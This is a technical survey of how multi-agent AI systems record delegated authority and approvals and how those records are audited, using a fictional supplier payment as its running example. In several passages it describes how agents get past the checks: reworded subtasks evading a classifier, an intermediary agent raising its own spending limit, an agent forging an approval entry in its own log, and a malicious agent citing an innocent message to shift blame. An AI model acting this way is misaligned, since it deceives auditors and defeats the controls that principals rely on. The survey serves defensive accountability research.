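Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) keeps the whole chain of delegation in one token. An agent that passes on authority adds a block with the narrower permissions and a reason for the handoff, and signs the block with its own key. The last agent can add a block that reports the result and the cost. That report is only the agent's own account unless somebody else countersigns it.

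Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) also uses a single token, which starts with a person's authorisation and a plain-language statement of what they wanted. A verifier checks the token's version, expiry time, original signature, handoff numbering, the signature on each handoff, the limit on handoffs and the session. It doesn't compare actions with the authorised scope, because Dalugoda leaves enforcement to other software. In version 0.1, the original issuer's key signs every handoff, so a valid signature proves that somebody recorded the handoff with that key, but not that the named agent made it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

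In Patil's SentinelAgent, only a central service can issue grants. The planner requests a grant on the payer's behalf, and the service signs it only if its scope fits within that of the existing grant. The service can also revoke a grant along with every grant derived from it. But the whole system depends on the service, so an attacker who takes it over can get around every check.

| | AIP | HDP 0.1 | SentinelAgent |
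|---|---|---|---|
| Whose key signs a handoff | The agent passing on authority | The original issuer | The central service |
| Is narrowing enforced? | Yes, by the checker | No | Yes, before the service signs |
| Can an outsider check the chain? | Yes, with public keys | Yes, with the issuer's public key | Not independently in the prototype, which signs with a secret key |
| How a grant ends early | Mainly through short lifetimes, under an hour | No mechanism; the default lifetime is 24 hours | The service revokes it |
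| Reported speed | Under 1 millisecond to check five handoffs | Under 2 milliseconds for ten, with no experiment described | About 9 milliseconds to issue a grant |

In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds. Prakash also reports that AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. Software of this kind gives the same answer every time, so the result is closer to six successful tests than to 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks. They have no rule against the other two, which were exceeding the allowed number of handoffs and leaving the reason blank.

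Patil tested SentinelAgent on 516 scenarios, including 150 attacks. It blocked every attack and no legitimate request. But Patil designed the attack categories around the properties that the system enforces, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The system also uses a small language model to compare each subtask with the user's original request. After training on 190 examples, the model caught 88 per cent of malicious subtasks, but only 13 per cent when attackers carefully reworded them. The perfect score did not depend on the model, because a list of permitted calls and a check on the type of output caught all 150 attacks by themselves.

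AIP's approach seems the most useful for a dispute between two companies, because an outsider can see whose key signed each handoff. Within a single company, being able to revoke a whole chain at once may matter more.

Agents may not need a new token format. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by a contributor to an IETF draft on agent identity, argues that OAuth and related standards already provide the parts and that the remaining work is to assemble them. The July 2026 version of that draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), treats an agent like any other running program, which needs a unique identifier and a short-lived credential. A working group has since adopted the draft, and the IETF's status page lists a successor, *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS).

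### What Dana's grant left out

Dana's grant covers the amount and the supplier. It contains nothing about account numbers, and neither does the narrower grant that the planner gave the payer.

| Detail of the payment | Term in the grant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 euros | At most 50,000 euros | Authorised |
| Payee named as the supplier | Approved suppliers only | Authorised |
| Account ending 4471 | None | The grant neither allows nor forbids it |

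Every signature in the chain is valid, every limit is respected, and the gateway lets the payment through. Dana authorised a payment of that size to that supplier, but nobody with authority decided that this account belonged to the supplier. An auditor therefore can't conclude from these checks that Dana authorised this payment.

The company could close the gap by putting the account number in the grant. But Dana would have to know the number in advance, which makes it hard to write a standing permission to pay all approved suppliers. It would be more practical to limit payments to the accounts in the company's supplier file, although a wrong account number in the file could still misdirect a payment.

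Suresh and Gao's AgentCap deals with the same gap by checking where a value came from. The company marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instructions, and others as untrusted, such as the text of incoming documents. It also lists the details that need protection, such as the recipient of a payment. If a protected detail appears only in untrusted material, AgentCap blocks the call. The account number on the supplier's invoice would fail this test unless it also appeared in a trusted source. The check only has to establish that the number has no trusted support, not whether it is a lie or a typing error.

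With AgentCap in place, no attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in AgentDojo or InjecAgent, two standard tests of hidden malicious instructions. These results come from a single run of each test and depend on correct labels. A company that marked its suppliers' invoices as trusted would have let the wrong number through.

### Approving the exact action

Human approval can leave the same gap. If Dana clicks "approve" on a message that reads "Pay the supplier 48,000 euros?", Dana hasn't approved a particular account number either. The software could also change a detail between the click and the payment, and the record of the click would look the same.

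The software can show the person the complete payment instruction before they approve it and put a hash of that instruction in the grant. Before the payment goes out, a gateway hashes the actual instruction and compares the result with the hash in the grant. If they differ, somebody has to approve the payment again.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a fictional case to show why it also matters who records the approval. In the case, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant before each external email with an attachment, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

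Email "tx-19" meets the policy. The agent's log refers to a grant, and the firm's authorisation server separately recorded that a user named Alvarez approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment. The mail gateway recorded a matching delivery four seconds later.

Two days later, the agent sends "tx-23", also with an attachment, to press@example.net. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez's account, which the agent's own chat interface recorded. The authorisation server has no grant for this email. If the server's log is complete, the email violated the policy despite the confirmation.

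The click is weaker evidence because the software under examination wrote the record of it. A faulty or manipulated agent could write the same entry when nobody had clicked, and an auditor with only that log could not tell the difference. The authorisation server is a separate system that the agent cannot write to, so its record is independent of the agent. That record is still not independent of the firm, so an outsider who distrusts the whole firm would want an anchor or a copy held elsewhere.

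According to Zhao, the AIMS draft takes a similar position. Confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and a system must tie them to a grant from the authorisation server. But the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action, not details such as the recipient. A log of Dana's payment could meet that minimum and still omit the account number. Zhao proposes adding these details to the audit fields and tying each approval to them.

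One objection is that people who must approve every action soon stop reading what they approve. Zhao proposes letting a person approve a limited batch instead. Dana could approve a list of ten payments at once, provided the list included the account number for each.

### Recording refusals and unused permissions

A log of completed actions omits refused requests, such as a first attempt by the payer to send 52,000 euros. It also omits permissions that no agent used.

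*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, August 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes recording each decision to allow or refuse an action, whether or not the action follows. The system that makes the decision signs both refusals and approvals. It also makes an entry when a permission begins, so a permission with no later entry is still open. An auditor could then distinguish a permission that expired unused from one that never existed. The entry cannot show whether an agent with an open permission is working or stuck.

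If an agent could have bypassed a refusal, the record of that refusal does not prove that the action never happened. Some systems only give advice, and the agent can act despite a refusal. The draft therefore requires each record to indicate whether the system that made the decision could also block the action.

It is harder to show that the approval came before the payment. Dana's company might approve the payment only after the supplier complains, then present the approval as if it had come first. If the hash in the approval matches the hash in the bank's record, both refer to the same payment, but the match does not show which came first. B calls this link between the two records correspondence and distinguishes it from precedence, the order of events.

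The draft describes two ways to prove that an approval came before a payment. One is to create an unpredictable code at the moment of approval and make the bank require it before paying. The payment must then have come after the approval, regardless of what any clock showed. The code must work only once, so that one approval can't cover many payments, and it must expire, so that a very old approval doesn't count. The other way is to have outside services time-stamp both the approval and the payment. If neither is possible, the record must be marked as showing only that the payment corresponds to the approval, not that the approval came first.

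By this standard, even tx-19 has a small weakness. The four-second gap between approval and delivery is calculated from the clocks of two systems inside the same firm. Zhao suggests that the mail gateway check the grant before it delivers an email, which would establish which came first without relying on clocks.

While an agent is still running, AgentCap logs each refusal with the reason and lowers the agent's trust score. With the default settings, the score starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.27 after three refusals or other suspicious results, at which point AgentCap cancels all the agent's permissions.

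### An intermediary that changed its own authority

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when authority passes through several agents. The experiment used Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging messages and tasks between agents from different developers. The test case was an invented medical claim in which a client starts the request, a patient's agent sets the terms of the authority, a hospital's agent validates the claim, and an insurer's agent decides on it.

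Each agent signed its own requests with a private key. A separate piece of evidence travelled along the chain and contained a hash of the terms, including the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the treatment. A message authentication code protected this evidence, and every component that created or checked it had the same secret key.

The researchers tried 15 kinds of interference, such as posing as another sender, changing the amount, inserting an unauthorised agent and reusing an old request. The system rejected all but one, in which they added permission to approve reimbursements to the authority that the patient's agent gave the hospital's agent. The software confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order but did not compare one agent's scope with the next, so it did not enforce attenuation. They ran this test on the path-checking software alone, and they note that it does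 not show that an outsider without the secret key could defeat the whole system.

A separate experiment revealed a more serious weakness. This time the attacker was the hospital's agent, which legitimately had the shared key. It raised the maximum from 120 to 9,000 euros, recomputed the hash and the authentication code, and signed a new request with its own private key. The insurer's agent ran all its checks and accepted the claim.

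The authentication code worked as designed, since it proves only that somebody with the shared key produced the evidence. An auditor could tell from the signature that the hospital's agent sent the request, but the evidence attached to it would not show that the patient's agent had allowed only 120 euros.

Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature on the terms throughout the chain. The hospital's agent could then pass on the authority but not raise the maximum without invalidating the signature of the patient's agent. AIP works this way. HDP 0.1 would have the same weakness as the experiment if the issuer shared its signing key with the agents.

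The full set of checks took a median of 5.1 milliseconds, excluding network time, and increased the message from 513 to 3,870 bytes. The experiment ran on one computer with synthetic data and four agents in a fixed order, so it offers little evidence about systems in which agents choose their partners as they go.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone or something used a particular key to sign particular data. To link the key to an agent, an auditor needs to know who or what could use it.

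Shared credentials make it difficult to connect an action to someone with authority to order it. If the planner, the checkers and the payer all log in to the bank with the same API key, a fixed password for software, the bank's records won't show which one acted. Kasselman and colleagues consider such keys unsuitable for identifying agents because anyone who copies one can use it, and many stay valid for a long time. They recommend short-lived credentials tied to a single agent, with private keys in protected hardware where possible.

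They also forbid giving credentials to the language model, so that a malicious document cannot make the model reveal them. This keeps the key secret, but a manipulated model can still send the harness a request for a harmful payment, and the harness will sign it with the genuine key.

Sometimes the signature belongs to a hosting company. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, describes platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a grant that identifies the agent, and the agent presents it to obtain access. The signature shows an auditor that the platform vouched for the agent, but the auditor has to rely on the platform to have named the right one.

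These distinctions may not matter yet for many systems. Dalugoda cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agent systems, only one of which signed its requests cryptographically.

Even perfect control of keys would not show what the approver understood. Suppose Dana had approved a grant that listed the account ending 4471. The record would prove that Dana's key approved that number, and perhaps that the number was on Dana's screen. Dana might still have misread it as 4417 or not read it at all. Zhao therefore treats what Alvarez understood or intended as something the records cannot establish.

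The wording of a task can also fit more than one purpose. In Patil's example, an instruction to compile data on outreach to veterans for partner organisations could be meant to support veterans or to sell their details to insurers. A signature on the instruction would be equally valid in either case. Dana's grant has a milder form of this problem. Dana wanted the supplier to receive the money, but signed a permission to pay approved suppliers up to 50,000 euros, and the payer stayed within it.

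## Joining the records of many agents into one history

A signed grant can connect the payer's action to Dana, but it doesn't connect the payer's log to the planner's log, or either of them to the supplier's. Even if every agent in the example keeps its own hash-chained log and every log passes its checks, the entries still carry times from different clocks, several agents act at once, and each company records only its own side of the handoff.

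*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* lists this fragmentation of evidence among the problems that arise when agents delegate work across companies' interfaces. A milder version occurs within a single company, where subsystems may use different log formats and keep records for different periods.

### Which event came first

Suppose the supplier's agent puts the wrong account number on an invoice and later notices the mistake. The agents other than the checkers exchange four messages: the supplier's agent sends the invoice to the planner, the planner tells the payer to pay, the supplier's agent sends the planner a correction, and the payer confirms to the planner that it has paid.

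The supplier's log records the correction at 10:00:03, and the payer's log records the payment at 10:00:05. The supplier argues that Dana's company paid the wrong account two seconds after the supplier corrected the mistake. But if the two clocks differ by a few seconds, the payment may have come first.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without relying on clocks. An event a "happened before" an event b, written a → b, in three cases:

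- a and b took place in the same process (here, the same agent), and a came first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- a → c and c → b for some other event c, so that a chain leads from a to b.

If no chain leads from a to b or from b to a, the two events are concurrent. The relation is a partial order because concurrent events have no order between them. If a → b, then a could have affected b, but it may not have.

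The planner's log shows that it sent the payment instruction before it received the correction. No chain of messages leads from the correction to the payment, or from the payment back to the correction, so the two are concurrent. That is more useful to an auditor than the two-second gap, because it means the correction could not have influenced the payment, at least through these four messages. (A phone call from the supplier to Dana would be another matter, and the logs would not contain it.)

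Lamport also gave a way to number events so that an event that comes before another in this order has a lower number. Each agent keeps a counter, called a logical clock, and raises it between events. Every message carries the sender's current number, and the recipient moves its own counter past that number before it records the receipt.

| Message | Sender and recipient | Number when sent | Number when received |
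|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, account ending 4471 | Supplier's agent to planner | 1 | 2 |
| Instruction to pay | Planner to payer | 3 | 4 |
| Correction, account ending 4417 | Supplier's agent to planner | 2 | 4 |
| Confirmation | Payer to planner | 6 | 7 |

The payment itself falls between the payer's receipt of the instruction and its confirmation, so it gets the number 5. Writing C(a) for the number of event a, the rule guarantees that

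if a → b, then C(a) < C(b)

A lower number doesn't prove that an event came before another. The supplier's agent sent the correction at number 2 and the payer paid at number 5, but no chain of messages connects the two events. Sorting all the events by number never puts an effect before its cause, but part of the resulting order is arbitrary. For example, the arrival of the invoice and the sending of the correction both have the number 2, so somebody has to choose a rule for breaking ties. An auditor should look for an actual chain of messages before concluding from the list that one event could have influenced another.

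Ordinary clocks can do the same job if, as Lamport showed, they agree to within roughly the shortest time a message takes to travel between the machines. Both methods assume that everyone follows the rules, so neither protects against a company that lies about its own events.

### One recorder or many logs

The simplest way to get a single history is to send every message through one recorder. In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) describe an idealised system in which a trusted party forwards all messages, so that every honest computer receives the same messages in the same order and can check all the others against a specification. They call this assumption unrealistic, since the trusted party would have to be reliable and able to reach every computer instantly. The overhead also grows at least with the square of the number of computers.

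A recorder that only receives copies of messages may also get the order wrong. In an example of Lamport's, one process sends a request to a central scheduler and then a message to a second process, which then sends its own request to the scheduler. The second request can arrive first. Similarly, the recorder could receive the payer's report of a payment before the planner's instruction that caused it.

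The alternative is for each agent to keep its own log and exchange signed receipts with the agents it deals with. Two companies can do this without agreeing on who runs a shared recorder. The drawback is that an auditor must later collect the logs, and some may be missing. *A2A-CaseVerify* (2026) assumes that the auditor may have no access to the agents, their servers or the original logs, and reconstructs a graph of the evidence offline from preserved records.

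Even if the supplier's log is perfect, proving that it contains the invoice does not prove that the planner received it. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) therefore limits each type of evidence to the claim it can support. Proof that a log includes an entry shows only that the logger committed to it, and a signed receipt is needed to show that the message was received.

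It matters whose key signs a receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) surveys several formats that their developers call receipts, but in some of them the platform that runs the agent holds the signing key, which makes the receipt closer to a signed log entry. One format later added signatures from both sides, so the server that provides a tool signs its own responses. To settle Dana's dispute, the supplier would need a receipt signed with a key that belongs to Dana's company.

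### PeerReview, step by step

Haeberlen and colleagues built PeerReview, a practical system for networks whose computers belong to different organisations. Each computer has its own signing key and hash-chained log, and is assigned a few other computers as witnesses.

Before sending the invoice, the supplier's agent logs that it is sending it and attaches to the invoice a signed statement of the log entry's number and hash. The planner checks the signature, logs that it received the invoice along with the statement, and returns a signed statement about its own entry. Each side then has proof that the other logged the transfer. Because the logs are hash chains, each side has also committed itself to its entire log up to that entry.

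**Consistency.** Recipients forward these signed statements to the signer's witnesses. A witness takes the planner's earliest and latest statements and asks the planner for every log entry between them. If the planner kept one log for the supplier and another for its own auditors, it could not produce a single chain that matched all the statements.

The witness replays the log on a reference program, a trusted copy of the software that the computer is supposed to run. The witness loads a saved state into the program, feeds in the logged inputs, and compares the program's outputs with the logged ones. Any difference counts as misbehaviour.

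A computer might refuse to hand over its log or acknowledge a message. Witnesses can't distinguish a refusal from a slow network, so they mark the computer as "suspected" until it answers their challenge. They mark it as "exposed" only when they have proof that it misbehaved.

The proof consists of signed statements and the relevant part of the log, so any other computer can repeat the check without trusting the witness. Nobody can produce such proof against a computer that followed its program.

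In one test, three computers in a shared email system falsely reported that a stored item did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. However, using five witnesses per computer raised average traffic in the email system from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. PeerReview can guarantee that it catches every detectable fault only in systems of up to hundreds of computers, but it can handle much larger systems if users accept a small chance of missing a fault.

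The guarantee requires at least one honest witness for every faulty computer, and it covers only faults that affect messages to honest computers. It also doesn't cover false information that comes from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Similarly, if an employee at the supplier typed the wrong account number into its billing system, the supplier's agent would still pass every check when it sent that number on.

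### Why replay fails for a language model

Replay works only if the same input always produces the same output. Two runs of a checker on the same invoice may word the approval differently or even cast different votes, and a witness would treat a harmless difference as misbehaviour.

Programs that use random numbers had this problem long before language models. A program normally derives these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so publishing the seed makes replay possible. But it also lets others predict the program's future choices. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) introduced a generator that lets others verify each past number without revealing the next one. Verifying a number took less than 10 microseconds.

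In principle, this could cover the random choice of words in a model's output, but not variation that comes from the hardware. According to Du and Chen, a server that processes several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences are enough to prevent an exact match. Their exact replays require fixed model weights, seeds and tool versions, and a server that runs one replay at a time with no other work. A company that uses a model through a provider's online service usually can't arrange this, so it has to repeat the run many times and accept a statistical answer.

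Even an exact replay could not show that the planner's answer was correct, because no reference program defines the correct answer. It could show that the planner ran the model it was supposed to run, but if that model misread the invoice the first time, the replay would repeat the error.

PeerReview's other steps still work, since none of them needs the model to produce the same output twice. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest checking the log directly against a specification where one exists. A witness could check Dana's spending limit and the number of votes this way. PeerReview also lets its users choose which parts of a program to check, so a company could log the model's output as if it were an outside input and replay only the harness. That would catch a harness that changed the account number after the model produced it, but not a model that chose the wrong number.

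### Audita's graph of messages

Audita, Du and Chen's system, goes back to a single recorder but makes the links between messages part of the record. Each message has five parts:

m = (a, π, C, φ, σ)

Here, a is the author, π is the content, C is the set of citations, φ is the intended effect, and σ is the author's signature over the other four. A citation is the hash of an earlier message that the author acted on. The intended effect is a change that others can check later, such as a robot reaching a position or, in Dana's case, money reaching an account. Recipients sign delivery receipts, and the recorder seals the messages under a Merkle root at regular intervals. A signed message takes 393 bytes.

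A single company can publish these roots in a transparency log. When several organisations are involved, Du and Chen propose that a group of them, such as the operator, the vendors and an insurer, sign each root together so that no single party can rewrite the record. Dana's company and the supplier could do this between themselves.

With the correction left out and the checkers back in, the record of the payment might contain eight messages.

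| Message | Author | Content | Cites | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | Permission to pay approved suppliers | None | The planner may arrange payments |
| 2 | Supplier's agent | Invoice, account ending 4471 | None | The supplier receives 48,000 euros |
| 3 | Planner | Request to check the invoice | 2 | The checkers vote |
| 4, 5, 6 | The three checkers | Approval | 3 | The vote passes |
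| 7 | Planner | Instruction to pay | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | The payer sends the money |
| 8 | Payer | Transfer order to the bank | 7 | 48,000 euros reach the account ending 4471 |

Drawing an arrow from each cited message to the message that cites it gives what Du and Chen call the command graph:

```
1 Dana's permission -----------------------------+

|
2 Invoice --+--> 3 Request --+--> 4 Approval ----+
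            |                +--> 5 Approval ----+--> 7 Instruction --> 8 Payment
            |                +--> 6 Approval ----+
            |                                    |
            +------------------------------------+
```

An auditor starts at the payment and follows the arrows backwards. If message 2 contained 4417 and message 3 contained 4471, the planner made the change. If message 2 already contained 4471, the error came from the supplier's side, in a message signed by the supplier's agent. The graph is also a partial order. The recorder had to list the three approvals in some sequence, but no arrow connects them, so nothing in the record suggests that one vote depended on another.

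The graph extends into the supplier's company only because the supplier's agent signed its message and both companies share the record. If the invoice had arrived as an ordinary email, the graph would begin with the planner's account of the invoice.

Audita then sorts the evidence into three groups. A message is certified if its signature and Merkle proof are valid, its citations lead to other certified messages, and its receipts agree with it. It is suspect if it is present but fails any of these checks. It is missing if a certified message, a receipt or a sealed root refers to it but nobody can produce it. If Dana's company deleted the invoice from the record, its hash would remain in messages 3 and 7, and an auditor would know that something was missing.

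In their proofs, Du and Chen treat a message as still certified even if one of its citations no longer leads anywhere. Read literally, the definitions would make such a message suspect, so the deletion would also make messages 3 and 7 suspect, and then the later messages too. Du and Chen's reading is more sensible, since otherwise anyone could discredit a whole history by deleting its first message.

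A certified message can still be false, like any signed statement.

### What a citation proves

When the planner cites the invoice in message 7, it signs a statement that it issued the instruction because of the invoice. Du and Chen call this an admission. The planner's operator can't easily deny it later, and an auditor doesn't have to guess the connection from the timing or wording of the messages.

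But the statement may be wrong. A language model produces its output from everything in its context, and nobody can tell from the output which parts mattered. The planner might cite all three approvals when the invoice alone had in effect determined its decision to pay, or it might leave out a message that influenced it. Audita's recorder rejects a command that cites nothing, but it can't check whether the citations are complete.

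An "admission" can also help the agent that makes it. By citing the invoice, the planner moves part of the blame to the supplier. Du and Chen show how an attacker can exploit this in a simulated factory, where a malicious agent issues a dangerous speed command only after another agent has sent a proper message, and cites that message as its reason. All the signatures are valid, and the innocent agent becomes part of the recorded chain that leads to the accident. To handle such cases, their causal analysis needs a separate check of whether the accused agent itself broke a rule.

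A citation is therefore best treated as a signed claim that an auditor can compare with other evidence. The order of events shows which messages could have influenced an action, and the citations show which ones the agent says did. Comparing the two can reveal a message that the agent received but did not cite. Suppose the planner had signed a receipt for the supplier's correction before it issued message 7, and then cited only the original invoice. The receipt would prove that the correction had arrived in time, and the planner's operator would have to explain why its agent ignored it.

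### What a handoff record needs

Citations link messages, but an auditor also needs to know what role and authority each agent had when it acted. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, requires an attribution record for every action. The record lists the chain from the original person through each agent, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority remaining at that point in the chain, and the rules the system checked, with their results.

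*From Playbooks to Decisions* (Addington, 2026) proposes a similar record for cybersecurity agents, called a decision card. In the Cyber Agent Coordination Protocol, a hunter agent finds suspicious activity and proposes a response, a policy agent checks the proposal against fixed rules and signs an approval, and a responder agent carries it out. The responder's signature covers both the proposal and the policy decision, so nobody can later attach the action to a different approval. The two records overlap, but each omits different things.

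| Field | SARC's attribution record | Decision card | Example from Dana's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain from the original person | Yes | No | Dana, planner, payer |
| Who chose the action | Yes | Yes, the hunter proposes it | Planner |
| Who carried it out, and how | Yes | Yes | Payer, through the bank's payment tool |
| Authority | Yes, what remains after each handoff | Yes, the policy agent's signature | Up to 48,000 euros to this supplier |
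| Rules checked | Yes, with results | Yes, the rule's number and a risk score | Spending limit and two-vote rule, both passed |
| Evidence for the decision | No | Yes, its location and hash | The invoice |
| What happened | No | Yes, with a signed receipt | The bank's confirmation |

Addington tested the cards on 50 simulated scenarios with two analysts, who had to find the evidence and the rule behind each action. They took an average of 8.6 seconds with unstructured logs and 4.9 seconds with the cards. The cards were also faster than structured logs with the same fields but no signatures, though Addington doesn't report by how much. Much of the gain may come from putting the information in labelled fields.

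Besanson warns against summarising when one agent reports back to another. If the planner's log records only "checkers approved", the auditor cannot see the individual votes or the authority behind them. After enough handoffs, every action may still have a named agent, but its connection to the original person is hard to trace. Besanson calls this attribution dilution. SARC therefore keeps each agent's full records as a branch of a tree. A tree suits a chain of command, in which each agent has one caller, but it does not naturally fit a payment that depends on an invoice and three votes, which needs something like Audita's graph. SARC leaves open how to treat agents outside the organisation's control, such as the supplier's.

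A complete handoff record can still omit part of the task. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) points out that a signature may protect a list of requirements that was already incomplete when the sender signed it. In the design it tests, the first agent copies each mandatory requirement word for word from the source, adds a version that software can check, and signs the list. Software then checks the final decision against every item. If Dana's company had a rule that payments may go only to the account on file, the list could carry that rule to the payer. A language model still extracts the requirements and may overlook one, but the exact quotations help an auditor compare the list with the source.

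## Decisions that a group of agents makes jointly

Besanson's and Addington's handoff records both have a field for the agent that chose an action. In Dana's case, that field would list the planner. But the planner could send the payment instruction only because at least two of the three checkers had approved the invoice, so neither the planner nor any one checker chose the payment alone.

Agents can also act jointly without voting. A program may merge many readings into one action, as when a swarm of robots averages its measurements. A pattern may also emerge from agents that each follow their own local rules, without anyone ever deciding on it.

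| How the action comes about | Example | What a ledger can record | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote or quorum | Two of three checkers must approve an invoice | Who could vote, how each voted, and how many approvals the rule required | Whether the voters judged independently |
| Merging rule | A program averages the readings of twelve robots | Each reading, the rule and the result | Whether the readings were true |
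| Emergent behaviour | Many companies' agents all pay as late as they may, and a supplier runs out of cash | Each agent's actions and messages | Which of these actions, if any, count as the decision |

### Proving that two checkers approved

A quorum is the number of members who must agree before a group can act. Suppose the bank's gateway requires cryptographic proof of two approvals before it releases Dana's money. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) describes two kinds of threshold signature that could serve as this proof. A group of n members can produce either kind only if at least t of them take part.

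A private threshold signature reveals neither the signers nor the number required. It suits a company that splits a web server's key among several machines and doesn't want attackers to know how many they must break into. An accountable threshold signature identifies everyone who signed, and the signers cannot produce one that frames somebody else. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a bank transfer that needs three of five executives. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank will want to know which three approved it.

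The simplest accountable version is a multisignature, in which each member signs with a separate key and the list of signatures is the proof. Bitcoin users rely on it widely. The list gets longer with each signer, but this hardly matters for three checkers.

With a private signature, an auditor who knows the two-vote rule can establish that at least two checkers approved Dana's invoice. The auditor cannot tell which two, or whether the other checker approved the invoice, rejected it or crashed. A multisignature would identify the signers, but it would not include a vote against the invoice. It would also omit a third approval if the software stopped collecting signatures after the second.

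Omitting rejections from the record is a serious problem under some voting rules. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a proposal fails if any member with a veto rejects it or if the rejections reach a set limit. Otherwise, it passes if it has enough approvals and goes to further review if it doesn't. Valid approvals alone can't prove that nobody used a veto, so the auditor needs the rejections too.

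A count of signatures may not be enough either. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes this rule for releasing a payment that an assistant agent requests for a person:

release = assistant signs AND (underwriter signs OR person signs)

The rule requires two of three signatures, but the underwriter and the person cannot release the money without the assistant. An auditor has to know whose signatures they are.

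*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) addresses the same choice for robots that install new software only after parties such as the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator approve it. It uses a plain list of signatures. A compact threshold scheme would have required the signers to create their keys together and exchange messages whenever they signed, and the design didn't need such a scheme yet. A plain list also looks like the better choice for Dana's company, provided that each checker has its own key and no single harness holds all three keys.

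### Hiding the signers until somebody has to know

Dana's company might want to hide the signers' identities from outsiders, because an attacker who learned that the first two checkers usually approve invoices would know to manipulate those two. Boneh and Komlo designed a signature scheme called TAPS for this situation. The public can verify that enough members signed but learns nothing else, while the holder of a secret tracing key can identify the signers.

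Their general construction works roughly as follows:

1. The checkers produce an accountable signature, which identifies them.
2. A combiner, the party that assembles the signature, encrypts it.
3. The combiner attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that the encrypted contents are a valid signature without revealing them.
4. If a dispute arises, the tracer decrypts the signature and reads off the signers.

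The scheme would become an ordinary accountable signature if the company published the tracing key, and nobody could ever identify the signers if the company destroyed it. A thief who stole the combiner's secret key could learn who signed but not forge a signature or frame another checker.

The general construction is slow, so Boneh and Komlo also built faster versions from a standard signature scheme. They describe a weaker form of tracing as well, in which the tracer can only test whether a particular set of members signed. This weaker form is nearly as good for a two-of-three vote, because there are only three possible pairs to test.

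TAPS still requires trust in the tracer. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) criticise its reliance on a central combiner and tracer in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, and propose spreading both jobs over several parties. Spreading the tracing would matter if the supplier suspected Dana's company of refusing to trace an embarrassing signature.

*Privocracy* (2026) describes a system in which members vote privately on whether to run a command on a shared computer system. If the command does damage, a majority can order an audit that reveals how everyone voted. The paper holds the members who approved the command responsible, along with the person who issued it. It also holds members responsible if they blocked a command that would have prevented harm. One weakness is that a majority that approved a harmful command could also vote against the audit.

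### One mistake, three approvals

Dana's three checkers all approved the invoice, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent checks would be, because they all read the account number in the same message from the planner. If the planner had already swapped the digits, each checker would have approved the wrong number. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that a large majority can reflect a single mistake when agents share their evidence.

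Suppose each of three checkers misses a wrong account number one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will miss it in 2.8 per cent of cases. If they always make the same mistake together, that figure rises to 10 per cent, and three checkers catch no more errors than one.

Counting votes in stages can distort the result further. Kurni examines how much information a branch lead must pass up for the final verdict to match the majority. For example, nine checkers might be split into three branches that each report only a verdict. If two branches approve by two votes to one and the third rejects by three to none, the top-level log records approval by two branches to one, although only four of the nine checkers approved.

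*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests finding the point where the agents' reasoning diverges and comparing the evidence on each side, instead of counting answers. That would not have helped Dana, whose checkers never disagreed. A simpler precaution is to log each vote with the checker's model version and a hash of the material it saw. If the version and hash are the same for all three checkers, an auditor should treat their approvals as little more than one.

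### A robot swarm that votes its members out

Robots in a swarm coordinate through local contact, without a central controller. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* explains that such a swarm copes well with a robot that merely breaks down, but badly with one that disrupts the others. Researchers call these disruptive robots Byzantine, whether they are faulty or malicious.

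*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) showed that a swarm could still reach agreement if its robots sent their readings to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and applies its rules automatically. In a 2023 system from the same group, robots had to pay a deposit in tokens for each reading. They earned tokens only if the reading was close to the swarm's average, so robots that kept sending outliers eventually ran out of tokens.

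That system assumed a fixed membership. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, found that it failed when half the robots were Byzantine from the start, because the honest newcomers then looked like the outliers. A Byzantine robot could also read the public rule, which rejected readings more than 10 percentage points from the average, and stay 9 points below the average. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that governs itself by voting through smart contracts.)

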